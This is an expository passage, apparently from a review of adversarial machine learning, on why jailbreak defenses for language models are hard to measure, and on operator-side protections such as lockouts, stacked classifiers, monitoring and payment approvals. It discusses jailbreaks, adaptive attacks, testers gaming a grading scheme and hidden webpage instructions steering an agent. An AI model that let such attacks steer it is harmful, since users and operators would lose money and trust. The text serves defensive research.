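For an image classifier, it is clear when an attack has succeeded and which changes the attacker may make. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that neither is clear for language models, so researchers can hardly tell whether a defense has improved anything. Two of the coauthors, Carlini and Tramèr, ran many of the retests of image defenses.

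The first difficulty is deciding whether a jailbreak has succeeded. It succeeds if the model's answer is harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and people who aren't experts in the subject have trouble judging whether a set of instructions would work. Researchers often use another language model as the judge. Some of these judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it contains nothing dangerous. A defense can also get a nearly perfect score by filtering answers with a model similar to the judge, because the filter and the judge then miss the same harmful answers.

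The set of allowed attacks is just as hard to define. With images, it makes sense to limit the size of the change because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the right answer becomes "dog". With language models, a dangerous answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so researchers usually allow every possible prompt, and some even allow the attacker to retrain the model. But if every prompt is allowed, asking the model to repeat a harmful text supplied in the prompt counts as an attack, although the answer reveals nothing new. Designers also need a bounded set of attacks for a certificate to cover.

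Testing is also harder. Text changes in discrete steps, which makes gradients less useful, and people still find stronger attacks than programs do. Most leading models are available only through their developers, who may change them without notice, so other researchers can't always repeat a test on the same system. Adaptive attacks succeeded in the retest of twelve language-model defenses, as one would expect if designers can't search for the worst case themselves.

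One of the four objections Rando and colleagues discuss is that the field has made its task harder by finally studying real threats, after years of work on toy problems. They don't dispute the value of this work, but they want researchers to keep it separate from scientific work on narrow, well-defined problems, where progress is measurable. They see little hope for the broad problems if nobody can solve the narrow ones.

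Others argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks because a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier has to answer "cat" for some inputs and not for others. The reply is that the same knowledge can take many forms, so designers can't easily define or test what the model must never produce. Methods that look for signs of bad behavior inside the model also resemble the detectors that failed on images.

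The third objection is that several imperfect safeguards together may reduce the risk enough, and Rando and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues' system as an example. They agree that such systems protect users, but criticize the complexity and secrecy that prevent outsiders from testing them properly. The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this may be true on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case, which matters more as models become more capable.

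Anthropic's tests provide evidence both for and against Rando and colleagues' concern about measurement. The company required the same level of detail each time, so it could roughly compare successive versions of one safeguard even though the questions and payments changed. Its testers also found weaknesses that led to a better design. However, Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring participants had mostly exploited the grading, which rewarded long answers even when they contained little of use. A developer can therefore measure progress against its own definition of harm, but developers with different definitions can't easily compare results, and their results don't set an upper limit on what attackers can do.

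### Protection around the classifier

Operators can also reduce the damage from a classifier's errors without changing the classifier. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws lessons from attacks on deployed Microsoft systems with millions of users. The researchers, most of whom worked at Microsoft, seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the software and the models. They therefore recommend that a system stop processing someone's inputs after several suspicious ones.

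If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting past a classifier and the system locks an account after five attempts, an attacker with one account has about a 5 percent chance of success. With 100 accounts, the chance is more than 99 percent. A lockout is therefore only as strong as the operator's control over new accounts. Stein and colleagues report that attackers create fake accounts in parallel to get around such limits. A lockout also doesn't help against an attack that someone has perfected on a substitute model, as with Magika, so in both cases the classifier still has to recognize the input.

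Adding more classifiers helps if they make different mistakes. Two checks that each miss 10 percent of attacks will together miss 1 percent if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if they fail on the same inputs. In *Ares*, Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) simulated a defender who answers each query with a network chosen at random from a group. An attacker who could see the gradients generally won, and adversarial training delayed this only slightly. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the attacker's success to gradients the networks share. In Anthropic's system, the errors of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, and the pairing of probe and classifier also withstood the most attacks. Using different kinds of evidence seems to matter more than using more models.

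Connecting several models can also create weaknesses. Evtimov and colleagues often traced failures to the ordinary code that combined the models' outputs. If one model let an invalid input through, the next received data it was never meant to handle. Testing each model on its own would miss this. Programmers can add checks between the components, but those checks may need a classifier to decide what is valid, and Evtimov and colleagues expect such classifiers to be vulnerable too.

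Monitoring limits how long a weakness remains useful to an attacker, and the theorem on reactive defense depends on it. Facebook relies heavily on users who report spam or reject friend requests. Attackers try to manipulate these reports, so Facebook gives more weight to reliable reporters and limits how much anyone can report. Monitoring protects later users but not the first victims, for whom the classifier is the only protection. It also works poorly when victims cannot recognize the attack.

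Weaknesses are often harder to fix quickly than to detect quickly. In some of the systems that Evtimov and colleagues studied, other programs used a model's stored outputs, so engineers had to keep the old version running, with its known weaknesses, until the new one had processed enough data, which could take a long time. Evtimov and colleagues found it more practical to leave the model unchanged and place separate defenses in front of it, which engineers could update quickly. Anthropic's classifiers work similarly, since the company can retrain them without retraining Claude. But such defenses don't remove the model's underlying weakness, so an attacker who gets past them can still exploit it.

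Finally, the operator can limit the consequences of a single wrong answer. Facebook's system can ask a suspicious user to prove their identity instead of disabling the account, which makes a false alarm less harmful. Similarly, StackShare's *How Pinterest Fights Spam Using Machine Learning* reports that the image-sharing site Pinterest quickly limits the distribution of posts with spam links and acts directly against users it confidently identifies as spammers. People review the uncertain cases, and users can appeal.

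Operators can set a stricter limit on an agent that reads webpages by having the surrounding program require the user's approval for every payment. A hidden instruction then cannot cause a payment on its own, even if it fools the model completely. The model may still give the user a false summary of the page, and the user may approve a payment without reading the details. Requiring approval for every small step would remove much of the benefit of having an agent, so the designer has to decide which actions are harmful enough to restrict. For the rest, security still depends on the model's judgment.

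### What practitioners report and what guidance asks of them

Many organizations that use machine learning have done much less than these operators. Ahmed and colleagues cite a small 2020 industry survey by Kumar and colleagues, in which most organizations knew about adversarial examples but had no tools to study or counter them. One respondent said the subject "looks futuristic". In "*Why do so?*", a later survey by Grosse and colleagues that Apruzzese and colleagues discuss, practitioners questioned why they should defend against such attacks at all.

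These answers may reflect reasonable priorities rather than carelessness. If phishers get past a detector with tricks that are decades old, a security team may be right to deal with those first. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that developers will not build a countermeasure against an unlikely attack, and that defenses which work only against attackers with limited knowledge are worth having because such attackers are more common. But a team without tools for finding adversarial attacks would have trouble knowing whether it had suffered one. Both surveys also predate the agents and screening classifiers described above, whose developers treat deliberate attacks as a current problem.

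In their 2025 taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues discuss the available mitigations and the theoretical limits on robustness, but don't promise a complete repair. They also note that improving one property of a system, such as robustness, can worsen another, such as accuracy, so each organization has to decide which matters most for its own use.
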